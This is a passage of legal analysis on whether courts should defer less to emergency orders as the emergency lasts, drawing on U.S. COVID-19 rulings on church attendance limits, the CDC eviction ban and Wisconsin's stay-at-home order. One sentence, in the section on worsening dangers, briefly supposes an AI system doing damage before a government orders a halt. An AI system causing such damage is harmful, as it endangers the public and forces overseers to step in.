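Stickman relied heavily on Alito's dissent, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Federal Judge Rules Pennsylvania Lockdown and Business Closure Orders Violate US Constitution* points out. He accepted that judges may defer to officials in "a fleeting crisis". But he wrote, "It is no longer March", according to the Butler Eagle, and he found that Wolf's administration had no end date in mind. The emergency had by then lasted longer than a natural disaster does, and nobody could say when it would end. Since the restrictions had become a "new normal", he gave them only ordinary deference.

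By September, Wolf had suspended the stay-at-home order and the business closures. Stickman ruled on them anyway because Wolf could bring them back at any time, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2020). WHYY's *Constitutional law expert* noted that the ruling did not cover masks, social distancing or the limits on restaurants.

The passage of time does not easily explain the ruling on businesses. Even without special emergency deference, most closures should survive rational basis review. Two weeks earlier, when the pandemic was nearly as old, Judge R. Barclay Surrick of the state's eastern federal district had dismissed due process claims against some of the same orders in *Paradise Concepts v. Wolf*. Stickman called the way Wolf had chosen which businesses to close "shockingly arbitrary", and this seems to have moved him at least as much as the passage of time.

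The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, vacated Stickman's decision as moot in 2021 because the disputed orders were no longer in force. It did not decide whether he was right about duration. His opinion shows how a judge could apply Alito's argument, but it is not binding.

### Whether courts should have relaxed the ordinary tests at all

Alito assumed that an initial period of tolerance was acceptable. But law professors Lindsay Wiley and Stephen Vladeck argued, in an essay they wrote while the first lawsuits were still under way, that judges should never have suspended ordinary review. Brian Hutler's *Public Health Deference* quotes their conclusion that broad deference in such emergencies is "neither normatively defensible nor compelled by precedent".

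One of their objections is that the case for suspending the ordinary tests depends on the crisis being short, and COVID-19 was open-ended from the beginning. Scheppele (2023) likewise observes that emergencies in general tend not to begin suddenly or end neatly, so there is no clear moment to restore the normal rules.

The lack of a clear end to a pandemic is a bigger problem for Holmes's approach than for Alito's, because Alito's lets a judge decide mid-pandemic whether officials have had enough time. But Alito didn't say how much time was enough. He thought four months was too long in Nevada, and other judges could reasonably have picked two months or a year.

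Wiley and Vladeck also argue that ordinary review would not have prevented governors from responding to the emergency. Most constitutional tests already weigh a restriction against the need for it, so a judge can treat urgency as one of the facts. They thought most of the early orders would have survived such review. A case from Alabama supports their view that courts could apply ordinary review early in the pandemic. In April 2020 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Alabama, left in place an injunction against the state's abortion restrictions. According to Reason's *Why Didn't COVID-19 Kill the Constitution?*, the judges applied the ordinary "undue burden" test while also citing the limits in Jacobson.

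The third objection is that officials can use a crisis as a pretext for abuse, and courts may be the only institution able to stop them. Wiley and Vladeck cite *Korematsu v. United States* as a warning. In that 1944 decision, the Supreme Court accepted the government's claim that military necessity justified excluding Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Closer review later may also come too late for the people affected now. Stricter review in July would not have helped the women whose abortions Texas postponed in April.

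The claim that the choice of test seldom matters is weakest for restrictions on worship, because in the first weeks of a new disease a governor may have too little evidence to pass strict scrutiny. Hutler worries that if courts abandon deference altogether, the threat of lawsuits will make officials too hesitant to act. He would keep deference but make governments earn it through transparency, accountability, public justification and consultation with the people affected.

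Hutler's test has no fixed expiry. A governor who published the evidence for a rule and revised it after criticism could keep a court's trust into the second year, much as New York's legislature did with its moratorium, while one who did neither might lose it in the second month. Pennsylvania would have had trouble meeting the test. Stickman observed that the full membership of the group advising Wolf was unknown and that it had never kept minutes of its meetings. Time still matters, because consultation takes longer than signing an order and nobody could expect much of it in the first week. But a judge would decide whether to defer by looking at what officials had done with their time, which is a better basis than the time elapsed.

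### What officials learn as an emergency continues

Alito was surely right that evidence accumulates, but it does not always support looser rules. States defended their limits on worship partly by citing evidence that services could become superspreader events, in which one person infects many others. One often-cited outbreak followed a choir practice in Washington State in March 2020. Better evidence might have led a careful governor to loosen the cap on quiet services in large buildings but ban singing. This would satisfy Alito's demand for more careful rules, although a church that wanted to sing would be no better off.

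New evidence can also go out of date. By November 2020, eight months into the pandemic, Gorsuch thought the reasoning of South Bay had expired, but Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan, was still urging broad discretion for officials in areas "fraught with medical and scientific uncertainties". Breyer's position becomes stronger if a new wave or variant arrives, because officials will again have to act before they know whether the virus spreads more easily, causes worse illness or evades a vaccine.

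A change in the emergency can justify more deference, but not a return to all the deference courts gave at the start. A more contagious variant would make it reasonable to ask whether 50 people in a room is still safe, but Nevada would still know how many people each building holds and how to enforce a percentage limit. A court could defer more to the governor on whether 50 people is safe and still expect a proper explanation for everything else.

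More time can help officials write better rules, but it can also lead them to add exemptions, and each exemption gives somebody left out a comparison to make in court, as in Kentucky. Sisolak's directive had separate sections for worship, bowling alleys, breweries, gyms and casinos, which allowed Alito to compare them. Scheppele remarks that crises produce law in immense quantities. More law means more distinctions, and some will be hard to defend, especially if powerful industries lobby for distinctions that favor them. The extra time helps officials only if they use it to check that the distinctions make sense together.

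### When the danger grows with time

Alito's argument is easiest to accept when the danger is steady or shrinking while knowledge improves, but he did not limit it to those conditions. He noted a "sharp spike" in cases since Nevada's casinos had reopened and still wanted the Court to demand more of the state. His reasons for tolerating emergency orders concerned what officials could know and do, so a rising death toll would not restore those reasons.

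A worsening danger strengthens the government's interest, so it can justify harsher measures. Kavanaugh accepted in his Calvary Chapel dissent that limits on worship "may be very strict" if secular organizations face the same ones. Suppose infections had doubled every month while doctors steadily learned how the virus spread. Nevada could have closed churches and casinos together, but it would have had no better reason than before to cap churches at a fixed number of people and casinos at a percentage of capacity.

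The argument is weaker when the danger changes faster than officials can study it. They may then know less in the sixth month than they thought they knew in the first, and Alito's case for tolerating blunt rules applies again. The argument is also weaker if a government declares an emergency early, while the harm is still small. A court that counts from the declaration might stop deferring just as the danger becomes serious. This could easily happen if a government ordered a halt before an AI system had done much damage.

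Counting from the last important change in the facts would make more sense. Officials would then have an incentive to announce such changes whenever their time ran short, so judges would need to check the claim, as Holmes did with Congress's declaration of 1922. Checking that builders had put up more apartments was fairly easy, but verifying a forecast that a danger will soon grow is much harder, and Holmes gave such forecasts the least weight.

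Ending a long restriction can also be dangerous. New York's legislators heard in 1942 that suddenly ending the mortgage moratorium, after more than eight years of postponed foreclosures, might cause a worse emergency than the one it was meant to relieve. Frankfurter accepted this as a reason to let the law continue. The rising repayments of principal gave him evidence that the state was winding it down. Without such evidence, the same reasoning would let a government keep almost any emergency measure by pointing to the disruption that ending it would cause.

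## From Roman Catholic Diocese to Tandon: how strict scrutiny was triggered

In *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo*, decided on November 25, 2020, the U.S. Supreme Court blocked a state's limits on worship for the first time in the pandemic. It had rejected the Nevada church's request four months earlier. The majority's unsigned opinion compared New York's limits on worship with the state's limits on businesses. Justice Samuel Alito voted with the majority, but the opinion did not use his argument that officials deserve less deference as an emergency goes on.

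### New York's red and orange zones

In October 2020, Governor Andrew Cuomo divided parts of Brooklyn and Queens into colored zones. Red zones covered places where infections had spiked, orange zones surrounded them, and yellow zones lay farther out. A house of worship in a red zone could admit 10 people or 25 percent of its capacity, whichever was lower. In an orange zone the limit was 25 people or 33 percent, and in a yellow zone it was half of capacity. The Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn and Agudath Israel of America, an Orthodox Jewish organization, challenged the red and orange caps.

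The majority first considered whether the caps were neutral toward religion. Agudath Israel argued, citing Cuomo's own remarks, that he had drawn the zones to take in Orthodox neighborhoods. The majority put the remarks aside because it thought the rules themselves were enough to show that the caps were not neutral. In a red zone, businesses that New York called "essential" could admit any number of people, and the list included acupuncturists, campgrounds, garages and all plants that made chemicals or microelectronics. In an orange zone, even non-essential businesses could set their own limits. A health department official had testified that a large Brooklyn store might have hundreds of shoppers inside, while a church nearby could admit only 10 or 25 people. Cuomo had also said that factories and schools had contributed to the spread of the virus, yet they faced less strict rules.

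Since the caps were not neutral, New York had to satisfy strict scrutiny, and the majority found that the caps were not narrowly tailored. They were tighter than the rules in many other hard-hit places and the California and Nevada limits the Court had left in place. About 14 of the 26 affected Catholic churches could seat at least 700 people. The diocese and Agudath Israel had also held services for months at 25 or 33 percent of capacity without an outbreak.

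Parmet (2022), in *From the Shadows*, objects that this reasoning suggests a state must wait for an outbreak at a particular church before it can act. That objection seems overstated, because the services had been running at reduced capacity, which is fair evidence that a large church did not need a cap of 10. But the evidence was less reassuring about November than about the summer. Justice Stephen Breyer pointed out in dissent that New York's daily new cases had risen from about 700 at the end of the summer to more than 4,800.

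New York's best argument was that it treated worship better than many secular gatherings. The zone rules closed theaters, concert halls and sports arenas entirely. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in a dissent that Justice Elena Kagan joined, thought this should have decided the case. She read the Court's two earlier rulings as allowing a state to restrict worship if it restricts comparable secular gatherings at least as strictly. Like Roberts in South Bay, she compared services to concerts, rather than to liquor stores or bicycle repair shops, where customers do not usually stay for an hour to sing and talk. She accused her colleagues of playing "a deadly game" by second-guessing health officials about where the virus spreads.

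Justice Brett Kavanaugh took the opposite view in a concurrence. He wrote that a state cannot defend itself by pointing to businesses it treats as badly as churches. Once the state creates a favored class of businesses, it has to justify leaving churches out.

Sotomayor replied that neither precedent he cited created such a rule. In *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990), the Court held that believers must obey a neutral law that applies generally, even if it burdens their religion. In *Church of the Lukumi Babalu Aye v. City of Hialeah* (1993), it struck down a law that let people kill animals for almost any purpose except religious sacrifice.

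Much of the later dispute follows from this exchange. Most states regulated worship more strictly than shops but less strictly than theaters. Sotomayor would uphold such a scheme if churches are more like theaters than shops, while Kavanaugh would require the state to justify treating shops better than churches.

### Whether the South Bay reasoning had expired

Justice Neil Gorsuch did rely on the passage of time. In his concurrence, he pointed out that COVID-19 had been a serious problem for only about three months when Chief Justice John Roberts deferred to California. With a second calendar year of the pandemic approaching, Gorsuch wrote, Roberts's rationale "has expired according to its own terms."

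This is true of what Roberts wrote about medical uncertainty (though a new surge had begun by November) but not of his points about accountability and expertise.

Gorsuch also thought the *South Bay* concurrence "was mistaken from the start", whether or not it had expired. He argued that *Jacobson* was a poor guide to limits on worship for three reasons. The Court had used a lenient test in 1905. Henning Jacobson had claimed an implied right to bodily integrity, whereas the Constitution expressly protects religious exercise. Jacobson could also take the vaccine, pay five dollars or show that he qualified for an exemption, while worshippers in a red zone had no comparable way out while Cuomo kept the caps. No other justice joined this opinion.

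Roberts, who dissented, answered that he had given *Jacobson* "exactly one sentence" in South Bay. He called New York's caps "unduly restrictive" and said they might well violate the Constitution, but he saw no need to rule because Cuomo had already moved the churches and synagogues into yellow zones. Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan agreed that the Court should wait, and Breyer thought it "far from clear" that the caps were unlawful during a surge. So although the vote was five to four, six justices, including Roberts, had serious doubts about the caps.

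### The second South Bay ruling

South Bay United Pentecostal Church returned to the U.S. Supreme Court that winter. California had sorted its counties into tiers by infection rate. In Tier 1, which covered most of the state, it banned indoor worship while letting most shops open at 25 percent of capacity and some other businesses at 50 percent or more. On February 5, 2021, the Court blocked the ban by six votes to three but let California keep a 25 percent cap on attendance and a ban on indoor singing and chanting.

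Roberts voted against the state this time, though he kept most of his reasoning from May. He repeated that courts owe elected officials significant deference on public health, and he accepted California's judgment that singing indoors spreads the virus. But he would not accept that the number of people who could safely worship "in the most cavernous cathedral is zero", which he thought reflected too little consideration of the interests at stake rather than expertise. "Deference, though broad, has its limits," he wrote. He did not mention how long the pandemic had lasted, so his vote probably changed because the rule had tightened from a 25 percent cap to a ban.

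Five justices went further than Roberts. Gorsuch wrote a statement that Thomas and Alito joined, and Barrett and Kavanaugh agreed with it except on singing. California had argued that worship was especially risky because many people from different households gather, sit close together, stay a long time and sing. Gorsuch replied that the state let crowds form in train stations and checkout lines, hairstylists touch their customers, and shoppers linger in malls. He added that California had not explained why narrower rules, such as a time limit on services, would fail.

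Gorsuch's statement ends by arguing that California could no longer defend extreme measures as a passing necessity, "if it ever could." The state's "temporary" ban had been in place since August 2020, and he wrote that officials had been "moving the goalposts" for months. By February, a majority of the justices had therefore endorsed a version of the argument that deference expires. The result did not depend on that argument, because the comparison with shops and salons had already triggered strict scrutiny.

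Kagan's dissent, which Breyer and Sotomayor joined, relied on the state's medical evidence. California had put the same limits on worship as on lectures, plays, films, political meetings and restaurants, and all of them could move outdoors with no limit on attendance. George Rutherford, an epidemiologist, had testified that shoppers spend less time near other people than worshippers do and are less likely to breathe in enough virus to fall ill. Film studios had to test employees as often as three times a week, which no congregation could realistically do. More than 3,500 Californians had died of COVID-19 in the previous week. Kagan complained that the Court's 19-line order left unclear whether the majority disbelieved the science or thought it irrelevant.

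Alito proposed a compromise on the remaining restrictions. He would have blocked the ban on indoor worship at once. He would also have enjoined the percentage caps and the singing ban, but suspended that injunction for 30 days. It would then have taken effect unless California "demonstrates clearly" that nothing milder would reduce spread in churches as much as the state's rules reduced it in other activities it called essential, so California could not have required churches to be safer than supermarkets.

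This turned Alito's argument from *Calvary Chapel* into a procedure. Officials would get some time, but they would know when it ended and what they had to prove. Neither the Court's order nor the other opinions gave California that much guidance. But thirty days may have been too short, because measuring how much a singing ban reduces infections would be difficult even in a year, and harder in one month of a winter surge.

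### Gateway City

Three weeks later, on February 26, the Court extended the ruling to a local ban on all indoor gatherings. The ban, in Santa Clara County, California, covered weddings, funerals, political events, film screenings and religious services, but shops could open at 20 percent of capacity. The Ninth Circuit upheld it because it applied equally to religious and secular gatherings. In *Gateway City Church v. Newsom*, the justices reversed that result, explaining in one sentence that the second South Bay ruling "clearly dictated" the outcome.

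The Volokh Conspiracy's *SCOTUS Enjoins Santa Clara County Prohibition on Indoor Worship* approves of the injunction and argues that nobody could reconcile the ban with *South Bay*. That is correct if shops are a fair comparison for churches, since the county allowed shops 20 percent capacity and banned indoor worship entirely. But the February 5 order in *South Bay* had no majority opinion, so the Ninth Circuit had to work out the rule by combining Barrett's concurrence with Gorsuch's statement. Gorsuch had stressed that California gave places of worship their own row in its spreadsheet of restrictions, and Santa Clara County had not singled them out in that way.

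### The four rules in Tandon

The Court finally explained itself at more length on April 9, 2021, in *Tandon v. Newsom*. Jeremy Wong, a pastor, and Karen Busch wanted to hold Bible studies and worship at home with people from more than three households. California limited all private gatherings to three households, whether religious or secular. By five votes to four, the U.S. Supreme Court granted an injunction and set out four rules that it said its earlier decisions had made clear:

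1. A restriction triggers strict scrutiny whenever it treats any comparable secular activity more favorably than religious exercise. It does not help the state that it treats other comparable activities just as badly or worse.
2. Whether two activities are comparable depends on the interest that the government says it is protecting. In these cases that meant the risk of spreading the virus, not people's reasons for gathering.
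3. The government has to prove that it satisfies strict scrutiny. If it lets other activities go ahead with precautions, it must show that worship is more dangerous even with the same precautions.
4. Easing a restriction during a lawsuit does not necessarily make the case moot. Challengers can still get an injunction if they face a "constant threat" that officials will bring the restriction back.

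The word "any" in the first rule settled the argument between Kavanaugh and Sotomayor in Kavanaugh's favor. Jim Oleske, in SCOTUSblog's *Tandon steals Fulton's thunder*, identifies this as the "most-favored-nation" theory of religious exemptions, which scholars and lower courts had debated for three decades. The name comes from trade, where a country with that status gets the best terms its partner offers anyone. Under *Tandon*, religious exercise gets the best terms a state offers any comparable secular activity.

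### Three households, hair salons and cinemas

California let hair salons, shops, personal care services, cinemas, restaurants and private suites at stadiums bring together more than three households. Because the state's interest was in slowing the virus, the majority asked whether these places were less risky than a Bible study at home. It said the Ninth Circuit had never found that they were, and had rejected the comparison simply because earlier cases concerned public buildings. The majority also said California had to explain why people could not worship at home in larger numbers with the precautions that salons used. The Ninth Circuit had said only that such precautions might not "translate readily" to a house.

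Kagan thought the majority had picked the wrong comparison. To her, a religious gathering at home most closely resembled a secular gathering at home, such as a book club or a birthday party. California allowed up to three households at each. She wrote that the First Amendment does not require a state to treat "apples and watermelons" alike.

She added that the state should win even if salons and shops counted as comparable to gatherings at home. The trial court had found, on uncontested expert testimony, that people at social gatherings stay longer and talk more than customers do. It also found that houses are usually smaller and less well ventilated than businesses, that people are less likely to wear masks or keep their distance at home, and that officials have a harder time enforcing those rules there.

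The Ninth Circuit's order supports Kagan's account of its decision. The judges held that the record did not show that homes and businesses posed comparable risks to public health. They listed the findings that Kagan repeated and noted that the challengers disputed none of them. They also described the 14 pages of precautions for personal care businesses, which included masks for everyone, symptom checks for workers and a limit of one customer in the reception area. The police can inspect a salon much more easily than a living room, which they usually need a warrant to enter.

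The record was not quite as strong as Kagan made it sound. According to the Ninth Circuit, the trial court had found that California "reasonably concluded" these things. A reasonable conclusion is enough for rational basis review, but strict scrutiny requires proof. The three-household limit also applied outdoors, where the poor ventilation of houses is irrelevant. California's evidence about small rooms could not justify that part of the limit, though the state might have had a good argument about enforcement in back gardens.

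The case therefore depended heavily on who had to prove that the activities were comparable. The Ninth Circuit put that burden on the challengers, and Parmet agrees that it belongs there because comparability triggers strict scrutiny. The *Tandon* majority never said otherwise, but it faulted the lower court for failing to find that salons were safer, so in practice a state loses if the evidence is unclear.

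### How each exemption adds to a state's burden

Under *Tandon*, an exemption can weaken a state's case in two ways. It gives challengers another activity to compare with worship, and they need only one comparable activity to trigger strict scrutiny. The state must then show that less restrictive rules for worship would not work, but the precautions it accepted for the exempt activity suggest that they would. Judge Patrick Bumatay, dissenting in the Ninth Circuit, called California's rules for small businesses "a sure sign" that it could tailor its limits on home worship more narrowly.

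The number of exemptions matters because a state has to defend all of them. Suppose it has a 90 percent chance of persuading a judge that any one exempt activity is safer than worship. With six exemptions and independent chances, it has about a 53 percent chance of defending all six. In practice the chances are not independent, since a judge who accepts one argument about ventilation will probably accept the next, but adding an exemption can never make it easier for the state to defend them all.

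Parmet calls this a "comparability trap". A state cannot avoid it by closing everything, because people need food and medicine, and hospital staff need transportation and childcare. In her example, a hospital early in a pandemic may spread the disease as readily as a church. If only risk counts, the two are comparable, and the state has to justify keeping the hospital open while it closes the church.

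A state would presumably win that case, but it would have to satisfy strict scrutiny. Caroline Corbin's earlier proposal, which Parmet describes, would have avoided the problem by considering how essential an activity is as well as how dangerous it is. Judge Frank Easterbrook had reasoned similarly in the Illinois case when he distinguished food production from worship. *Tandon* bars judges from using that reasoning to decide which activities are comparable.

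The test guards against favors for powerful industries, such as those Gorsuch saw for casinos in Nevada and film studios in California. A state can also comply fairly simply by letting churches open with the same precautions as shops. That works well if the state was merely careless about churches, but if services really are more dangerous, the state must either prove it to a skeptical court or tighten its rules for shops that were doing little harm.

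### Why easing a restriction did not end the case

All the governments in these cases loosened their rules, or promised to, before the Supreme Court ruled on them. Cuomo reclassified the Brooklyn and Queens neighborhoods after the diocese filed its application. Santa Clara County told the justices on February 25 that it might allow indoor gatherings again on March 3 if the data kept improving, according to WORLD's *Supreme Court sticks up for Silicon Valley churches*. California changed its policy on home gatherings shortly after the *Tandon* application, but the old limit was to stay in force until April 15.

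The dissenters in the New York case argued that nobody needed an injunction yet, though none claimed that the case was moot. Roberts saw no point in "telling the Governor not to do what he's not doing", and Breyer thought the Court could decide a new application within a day or two if the caps returned. The majority answered that Cuomo had changed the zones without notice eight times between October 21 and November 23. If he did so again late in a week, the Court might not be able to act before the next Sabbath.

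Gorsuch suspected that waiting would let officials avoid judgment by lifting the caps whenever the justices were about to rule and restoring them afterward. Kavanaugh added that an injunction would do no harm if the caps never came back. Sotomayor objected that if infections rose again, an injunction would keep Cuomo from using the measures that she credited with bringing them down.

Kavanaugh's point holds only if the caps were unnecessary or unlawful, which was the question in dispute. Still, the majority had the stronger argument about timing, because the diocese had already waited 13 days and many of its churches celebrated Mass daily.

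The rule has limits. Under *Tandon*, easing a restriction does not "necessarily" end a case, but it still can, and the Third Circuit dismissed the Pennsylvania dispute as moot later in 2021. Almost any governor could issue a new order, so that power alone can't be enough to keep a case alive, and the *Tandon* majority stressed California's record of shifting its targets. Frequent revision had helped the state in the New York mortgage case of 1945, but in 2020 and 2021 it became evidence that officials might bring a restriction back. *Tandon* does not give judges the means they need to tell an official who is following the infection rate from one who is dodging a ruling.

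### Rules made on the emergency docket

The Court made all these decisions on its emergency docket, and critics object to how much law it made there. Kagan wrote in *Tandon* that the majority had to rely on "separate opinions and unreasoned orders" for its supposedly clear rules. *Tandon* cites *Gateway City*, which cited the second *South Bay* ruling, and that ruling had no majority opinion. The Daily Journal's *5 churches seek permanent end to worship bans* quotes a complaint that the justices decided *Gateway City* "without any analysis at all of the county's gathering rules".

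Oleske's objection concerns *Fulton v. City of Philadelphia*, a dispute about a Catholic foster care agency. Lawyers in that case had asked the justices either to overrule *Smith* or to adopt the most-favored-nation theory. The majority adopted the theory in *Tandon* while *Fulton*, which had full briefing, was still pending. Douglas Laycock, the theory's leading proponent, had warned the Court in *Fulton* that the theory would raise many questions, including which secular exceptions count as similar enough, and *Tandon* left most of them open.

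Defenders can reply that a church that waits a year for a full hearing loses a year of services, even if it wins. Gorsuch argued in the New York case that ruling at once would "establish clear legal rules" and spare both sides "endless emergency litigation", and Kavanaugh also spoke of "needed clarity". The justices had some reason to be impatient with the lower courts, since by the majority's count *Tandon* was the fifth time they had rejected the Ninth Circuit's approach to California's limits on worship. The majority's position also had some basis in the separate opinions of February 2021, which together added up to five votes.

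This defense justifies quick injunctions better than it justifies broad rules. The justices could have blocked New York's caps because of Cuomo's remarks about Orthodox Jews, as Parmet suggests, or because a cap of 10 made no sense in a church that seats 1,000. Either ground would have protected worshippers that weekend without affecting much other law. The hoped-for clarity also came slowly. California lost repeatedly, partly because the Court explained so little in its early orders, and Kagan had warned in February that officials would have to guess which restrictions the Court would strike down next.

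Two members of the *Tandon* majority, Barrett and Kavanaugh, had become more cautious by October 2021, when the Court refused to block Maine's vaccine mandate for health workers. Barrett wrote for both that the justices should not use their discretion to take up such a case without full briefing and argument. Gorsuch, Thomas and Alito dissented, arguing that Maine's medical exemption was comparable to the religious exemption the state had refused.

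The Court did not cite its pandemic rulings when it decided *Fulton* in June 2021. It ruled for the foster care agency because Philadelphia had kept the discretion to grant exceptions, and it left *Smith* in place. Lower courts have since disagreed about how similar exempted secular conduct must be to religious conduct to trigger strict scrutiny. The Daily Signal's *Can Colorado Exclude Catholics From 'Universal' Preschool Program?* reports that, according to the challengers in a Colorado case, four federal appeals courts and three state supreme courts ask whether the exempted conduct undermines the government's interest in a similar way to the religious conduct. The challengers say that two other federal appeals courts and two other state high courts consider only exemptions for identical conduct.

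That case, *St. Mary Catholic Parish v. Roy* (2026), gives the justices a chance to settle the disagreement after full briefing. Colorado pays for children to attend preschool, but participating schools may not turn families away on grounds such as sexual orientation or gender identity. Catholic preschools want an exemption and say the state allows others. Walsh (2026) reported in *Can This Religious Preschool Exclude LGBTQ Families and Still Get State Funding?* that most of the justices seemed inclined to side with the preschools at the argument on November 3, 2026. If the Court rules for the preschools because the state allows similar exemptions, it would extend the *Tandon* comparison well beyond emergency orders.

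## Orders that outlasted the statutes behind them

The worshippers in *Tandon* won because the Supreme Court thought California was probably violating a constitutional right. An emergency order is also unlawful, even if it is sensible, when it exceeds the powers of the governor or agency that issued it. Landlords and medical clinics rarely had a right that triggered strict scrutiny, but some defeated orders by arguing that no statute authorized them. A state legislature and a taxpayer won the same way.

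Chief Justice Roberts's worries in *South Bay* about judges' expertise and accountability largely don't apply to this argument. A judge needs no medical training to decide whether 60 days have passed. And a judge who holds a governor to a statute is enforcing a decision made by other elected officials.

### The federal eviction moratorium

In March 2020, Congress banned evictions for 120 days from properties with federal assistance or federally backed loans. It let the ban lapse in July. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) then issued a much wider ban on its own authority. It protected tenants across the country who declared financial need, and landlords who violated it faced criminal penalties.

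The end date of the federal eviction ban changed repeatedly, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Alabama Association of Realtors v. U.S. Dep't of Health and Human Services* and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Alabama Assn. of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Servs* (2021).

| Date | Event | End date |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Congress bans evictions from federally supported housing | July 2020 |
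| September 4, 2020 | The CDC's nationwide ban takes effect | December 31, 2020 |
| December 2020 | Congress extends the CDC's ban | January 31, 2021 |
| January 2021 | The CDC extends it | March 31, 2021 |
| March 2021 | The CDC extends it | June 30, 2021 |
| June 2021 | The CDC extends it | July 31, 2021 |
| August 3, 2021 | The CDC issues a new ban, three days after the old one lapsed | October 3, 2021 |
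| August 26, 2021 | The Supreme Court clears the way for evictions | None |

Congress expressly extended the CDC's eviction ban only once, for January 2021. Otherwise the agency relied on section 361(a) of the 1944 Public Health Service Act. The section's first sentence allows the agency to make whatever regulations it judges necessary to stop disease from spreading between states. The next sentence lists inspection, fumigation, disinfection, sanitation, pest extermination, the destruction of infected animals and articles, and "other measures". Officials had mostly used the section to quarantine infected people and to ban the sale of animals that carry disease, such as small turtles with salmonella.

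Realtor associations and property managers in Alabama and Georgia sued, and on May 5, 2021, a federal trial judge in Washington, D.C. held that the CDC had no authority to ban evictions. Nine days later the judge suspended that ruling while the government appealed, so landlords still could not evict. The federal appeals court left the suspension in place on June 2, and the plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to lift it.

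### Kavanaugh's vote in June and the ruling in August

The Supreme Court voted five to four on June 29 to leave the CDC's eviction ban in place. Howe (2021), in *Divided court leaves eviction ban in place*, reported that Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh voted with Justices Stephen Breyer, Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan. Only Kavanaugh (2021) gave reasons, in a single paragraph in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services*. He agreed with the landlords that the ban was unlawful, but voted to leave it in place because the CDC planned to end it "in only a few weeks", on July 31, and the extra time would help officials distribute the rent assistance that Congress had funded. He added that any extension past July would need new legislation.

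Kavanaugh thought the ban was unlawful, but its end date affected his view of the remedy, because judges deciding whether to suspend a ruling also weigh the harm to each side. A landlord who has gone without rent for months loses relatively little by waiting another four weeks, while tenants could be evicted just before their assistance arrives if the ban ends suddenly. In the Texas abortion case, by contrast, Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan had treated the order's expiry date as evidence that the order itself was constitutional.

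The Volokh Conspiracy rejected Kavanaugh's reasoning and noted that the landlords had filed their application on June 3, with a response due on June 10. Little time remained before the order expired when the Court ruled on June 29, partly because the justices had taken nearly four weeks to rule. Leaving an order in place because it will soon expire rewards delay by the court as well as by the government.

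The ban expired on July 31, and Congress did not act. On August 3 the CDC imposed a new one, limited to counties with substantial or high transmission of the virus. The landlords went back to the trial judge, who now thought the suspension of her earlier ruling was unjustified because five justices had signaled that the government would lose, vaccines and rent assistance were reaching more people, and landlords' losses were growing. But she felt obliged to follow the appeals court's earlier decision. The appeals court again refused to lift the suspension, and the landlords returned to the Supreme Court on August 20.

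Six days later the U.S. Supreme Court lifted the suspension, over three dissents. The unsigned majority opinion read the 1944 list as a guide to the kinds of measures Congress had in mind. Fumigation kills the source of a disease directly, while an eviction spreads disease between states only if the tenant moves to another state while infected. The majority also expected Congress to speak clearly before an agency used a power of such economic and political importance. The ban covered at least 80 percent of the country and between 6 and 17 million tenants at risk of eviction. The majority asked whether section 361(a), if it allowed that, would also let the CDC order free grocery deliveries or free computers for people working from home.

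The end date had been Kavanaugh's reason for waiting in June, but by August it counted against the government. The majority observed that officials had had three more months to distribute rent assistance since the trial judge suspended the ruling. Congress had also known that a further extension would almost certainly need legislation, and had not passed any.

Breyer's dissent, which Sotomayor and Kagan joined, stressed that the Delta variant had pushed new cases to about 150,000 a day. Fewer than 20 percent of counties would have met the new order's criteria in late June, but more than 90 percent did by late August. Breyer also argued that the statute plainly allows quarantines, which restrict people more than an eviction ban does, and that Congress had accepted the CDC's reading when it extended the ban in December 2020.

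Congress's extension of the eviction ban suggests that it did not object to the CDC's use of section 361(a), but the extension lasted only one month and Congress never renewed it. Breyer's figures on the Delta variant are strong evidence that the ban was useful in August, but they do not rebut the majority's argument about authority, because a worse outbreak does not change what Congress authorized in 1944.

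The two votes suggest that a judge may leave an order he considers unlawful in place a little longer if it is about to end, provided that officials respect the end date. The evidence is thin, though, because Kavanaugh spoke only for himself in June, and Roberts never explained his vote or why he did not join the dissent in August. The majority's reading of the statute would probably have ended the ban even if the CDC had extended it without a break. Kavanaugh had also made clear in June that he would tolerate the ban only until July 31.

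### Wisconsin's stay-at-home order

The eviction ban was legally defective from its first day, so the landlords could in principle have won much earlier. Challengers to a stay-at-home order in Wisconsin won early.

Wisconsin Governor Tony Evers declared a public health emergency on March 12, 2020. Twelve days later Andrea Palm, his choice to run the state's health department, ordered everyone to stay at home until April 24. Palm cited the health statutes and the governor's declaration. *Went Too Far*, by the law firm Taft, notes that the legislature did not challenge this order.

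On April 16 Palm issued a replacement, Emergency Order 28, to last until May 26. It required people to stay at home with limited exceptions, banned non-essential travel and closed businesses that Palm did not consider essential. Anyone who disobeyed risked 30 days in jail or a $250 fine. This time Palm relied only on the department's own powers over communicable diseases. The legislature sued five days later.

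In *Wisconsin Legislature v. Palm* (2020), the Wisconsin Supreme Court struck down a statewide COVID-19 order on May 13 by four votes to three. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote that an order covering everyone in the state is a "rule" under Wisconsin law, and that an agency must follow a set procedure to make one. In an emergency, the agency can skip the usual notice and hearing, but the resulting rule lasts only 150 days unless a legislative committee extends it. The agency had not used the emergency procedure, so the order was unenforceable.

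Roggensack also held that the order went beyond the health statutes, whatever procedure Palm had used. The department could quarantine people it suspected were infected, but Palm had confined the whole population. Under a 2011 state law, Wisconsin agencies have only the powers that statutes explicitly give them, so Roggensack refused to treat a vague provision authorizing "all emergency measures necessary to control communicable diseases" as permission to close most businesses.

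Palm had argued that the order was not a rule because it responded to "a specific, limited-in-time scenario". Roggensack replied that whether an order is a rule depends on whom it covers, not on why an agency issued it. She also doubted that this order was temporary, even though it was due to expire on May 26. Four days after issuing it, Palm had published a reopening plan with no end date, under which restrictions would continue until the state met criteria she had chosen.

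The opinion contains an early version of the argument that emergency deference expires. Roggensack wrote that a forest fire leaves no time for debate, but a pandemic lasts "month after month", and a governor cannot rely on emergency powers indefinitely. She said the 60 days of a governor's emergency declaration were more than enough time for the department to make a proper rule. She asked only that officials use the time they gain to follow the required procedure, while Alito argued ten weeks later that they should use it to write better policies. Her comments on the governor were not essential to the decision, since nobody had challenged Evers's own powers.

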